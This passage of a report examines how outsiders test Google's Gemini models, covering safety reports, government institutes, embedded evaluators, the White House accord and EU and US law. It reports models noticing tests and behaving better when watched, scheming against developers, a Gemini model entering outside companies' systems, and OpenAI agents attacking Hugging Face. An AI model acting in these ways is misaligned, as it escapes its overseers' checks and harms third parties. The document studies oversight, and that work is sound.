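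A reader cannot check that comparison. The report refers to the "third party evaluator(s)" in each area, so it is unclear whether there was one group or several, and it omits their questions, their scores and the length of the tests. The evaluators also tested an earlier version of the model. Google ran its own further tests and concluded that the final version was not materially different.

One outside group, Panoplia Laboratories, is named. It ran a randomised trial of whether language models, including the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with biological laboratory work more than internet access alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google co-founded, coordinated and partly funded the trial.

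A commentary on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, credited Google with publishing on time but complained that it had not named its testers. About three weeks after the release, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as three of the groups involved in testing its models, including Gemini 3. The announcement, which was about closer cooperation with the UK institute, did not match the groups to the findings in the safety report.

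Google's assessment of chemical and biological risk also shows how much the result depends on who sets the thresholds. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro scored better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about the same on a virology test, but Google reported that the newer model had not reached the threshold. Google had since revised its framework to measure expected real-world harm instead of mainly the model's ability. That may well be a better measure, since answering questions about a virus is much easier than growing one. But outsiders cannot tell whether the result changed because of the model or because of the new framework.

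### What Google reported about Gemini 4 Argon

Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report for Argon. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on 13 October, the day Argon opened to the public.

This time Google wrote that it could not rule out that Argon, without added safeguards, was approaching three thresholds, which concern help with cyberattacks, information about biological weapons, and the ability to evade human oversight. Google says it added new protections in response.

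The contents pages of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) list separate sections, each about a page long, on outside testing for weapons-related risks, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They list no such section for the risk of people losing control of the model, although one of the three worrying thresholds concerns that risk. This suggests that Google relied mainly on its own judgement there, though outsiders may still have examined the question.

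In *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*, Mowshowitz welcomed the length of Google's report but found many of its scores impossible to interpret. He also noticed that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some tests and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, and that Argon won every time. Choosing the weaker of the two for each test would produce that pattern even if Argon had improved less than it seemed.

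He also pointed out that Argon recognises far more often than earlier models that it is being tested, which is as much a problem for outside testers as for Google. If a model behaves better during tests than in ordinary use, passing a test is weaker evidence that it is safe.

Outsiders learn of some test results through the press as well as through official reports. In May 2026, a Gemini model entered outside companies' systems during a contractor's test. Google confirmed this in September, after a press report.

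### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023. It does this under voluntary agreements with developers, some of whom give it models before release. On 12 October 2026, the day before its public release, the British AI minister Kanishka Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing Argon, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

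Such access is fragile, as events in the weeks before that announcement had shown. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute might not receive the two companies' new models. The White House had reportedly asked them to withhold the models from British testers until the US government had finished its own tests. The institute confirmed one case, writing that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

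Narayan said the government had spent several weeks negotiating with Washington and the companies "to retain access", according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He was confident of the outcome but warned against treating it as permanent when a country relies on someone else's technology. The British institute therefore needs consent from the developer and, at least in practice, from the developer's government.

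In the United States, CAISI is mainly responsible for testing, and it has examined OpenAI's models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. A presidential order in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. Google voluntarily gave the US government early access to Argon, according to The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*.

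Governments have reasons to keep some findings secret, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a cyberattack could help attackers. But secrecy limits what other researchers can learn. The UK AI Security Institute had been testing models for about two years before it published its first public analysis of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report is useful to governments, but it covers trends across many systems and does not let a university check Google's claims about a particular Gemini model.

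### Non-profits and universities

METR, Epoch AI and ARC Prize are non-profits that publish their own measurements of AI systems. Epoch AI publishes its index, METR estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, and ARC Prize tests models on puzzles, some of which it keeps private. Like universities, these groups choose what to measure and do not need Google's approval to publish results from a model that is already on sale.

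Outsiders can also check Google's reasoning when the company publishes enough of it. Google DeepMind once explained in detail why it believed a model was incapable of scheming (secretly working against its developer). Outside reviewers with no special access to the model found new problems that affected how far the argument applied. A one-page summary of an outside test gives reviewers much less to examine.

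### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a finished model has limits that skill cannot remove. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of scheming, described three in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). First, a model can do harm inside the company long before its release. Second, many risks depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Third, the model may notice that it is being tested. Apollo proposes placing evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo would benefit from such arrangements, but its first two points hold whoever does the testing.

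Anthropic and OpenAI promised this kind of access in September 2026. Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. The arrangement gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

OpenAI had already run a short pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* described the pilot's terms. In November OpenAI signed agreements on considerably different terms with METR, Apollo and two other groups, Transluce and Goodfire.

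| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | October 2026 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| Evaluators | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Escorts on site, and devices that stay there | OpenAI can withhold some information and chooses which staff they interview |
| What the public gets | METR's findings, over which Anthropic has no veto | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Two reports |
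| Redactions | Only in narrow categories, and METR can object publicly | OpenAI decides, and the evaluators cannot disclose them | OpenAI can request them, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Of the three agreements, METR's gives the evaluator the strongest publication rights. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic requires such evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike Anthropic, a bank cannot choose its examiners. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights than METR. SecureBio, which is reviewing part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

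OpenAI's agreements attracted more criticism. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of a team. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI describes the access as deep and says it includes source code, training data and conversations with researchers, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

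Apollo's project shows how much the scope of access matters. Apollo planned to test four claims about OpenAI's models:

1. Training did not reward them for working against their developers.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. They have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

This follows the method in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which the developer makes specific safety claims and the evaluator tries to confirm or disprove them. Each claim needs different evidence. For example, training records are relevant to the first, while the third requires records of how staff used the models.

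*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that in early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. If Meinke's description is right, Apollo could say little about the third claim, however skilled its staff.

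Google appears not to have announced such an arrangement by early December. The known outside testing of Gemini still comes mainly from groups Google selects and from government institutes. But Google has made a broader commitment to outside assessment.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long and voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It calls for four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, a team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside assessment, and board oversight.

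After US officials met with the signatories on 3 December, the White House said each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. A committee of independent board members should meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by the end of January.

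If Google keeps to this timetable, it will soon have an outside auditor for the safety of its models. But Google will choose and pay the auditor, and the published milestones do not include a public report. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a "giant loophole" in the accord's provision for outside assessments and asked who would audit the auditors. She heads a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter rules about who can do the work. Her question is still fair, because financial auditors answer to professional bodies and regulators as well as to their clients, while AI auditing is too new to have such oversight everywhere.

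An auditor also needs a clear question and enough evidence to answer it. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) made this point about the embedded evaluators, and it applies equally to the accord. An audit might confirm that Google has a monitoring team and follows its own procedures without showing whether those procedures detect dangerous behaviour.

### What the law requires

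**European Union.** The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can request information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. These powers cover Google because it offers Gemini in the EU.

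Google has signed a code of practice that explains how developers can meet their duties. For models that could pose large-scale risks, the code calls for qualified outside evaluators as well as internal tests. A developer can go without outside evaluators if, for example, its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or it has searched for evaluators and found none suitable. The code also provides for checks after release, with free access for an adequate number of independent evaluators. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample safety policy for developers, also lists outside assessors under monitoring after release.

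Of these rules, this one comes closest to opening Gemini to universities. An academic group could apply to be an evaluator, and the Commission could appoint academics as experts. But the code lets the developer choose the evaluators, within published criteria, so no university has a right to access. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the code's safety measures with companies' existing practices. A similar comparison after a year or two of enforcement would show whether the rules had changed anything.

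California already requires large frontier developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk. This almost certainly covers Google, but a company can comply by reporting that outsiders did very little. The state's registry of auditors should make it easier to find qualified evaluators, though being listed does not alone give an auditor the right to examine Gemini.

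Illinois goes further by requiring audits starting in 2028. The requirement will likely cover Google because it is one of the largest developers. But only the auditor gets access, not researchers in general. A university could benefit if the findings became public or if it did the auditing itself.

### Do specialist institutes make the academic lag irrelevant?

Even if universities are years behind Google, there is a reasonable case that this doesn't matter for safety, because specialists now check the models. The UK institute can test models before release, and METR's team at Anthropic can examine internal systems that no university researcher could reach through an API. These specialists have not had to build a rival to Gemini to do this work.

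There are very few outside evaluators. METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo has tested models for both OpenAI and Google. Even the best-known groups can spare only a handful of people. Two METR employees and a colleague from another non-profit had six days on site to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

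Having so few evaluation groups also makes labs more reluctant to share secrets with them. Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR partly because METR's evaluators may also work for its competitors. More groups would ease the pressure on each one, and universities would be an obvious place to train their staff.

Specialist evaluators depend on developers' consent as much as universities do, and may have more to lose. A university that publishes an unwelcome result about Gemini can usually keep using the public API, but a group that relies on pre-release access could lose it if the developer objected to its findings. Apollo's public complaint about OpenAI shows that this risk does not always silence evaluators, but also that a signed agreement did not settle what Apollo could examine.

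The specialists' remit is also narrow. They mostly test whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, manipulates people, or acts against its developers. These are reasonable priorities for a small number of experts, but they leave out most of what people use a multimodal model for. A bank could not learn from the published outside findings on Gemini 3's safety whether the model misreads charts, and a hospital could not learn whether it can follow a long video of an operation. University researchers with only paid access did find errors with charts.

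Specialists can therefore make up for much of the academic lag where they have good access and can publish what they find. Outsiders have less access and less freedom to publish at Google than METR now has at Anthropic.
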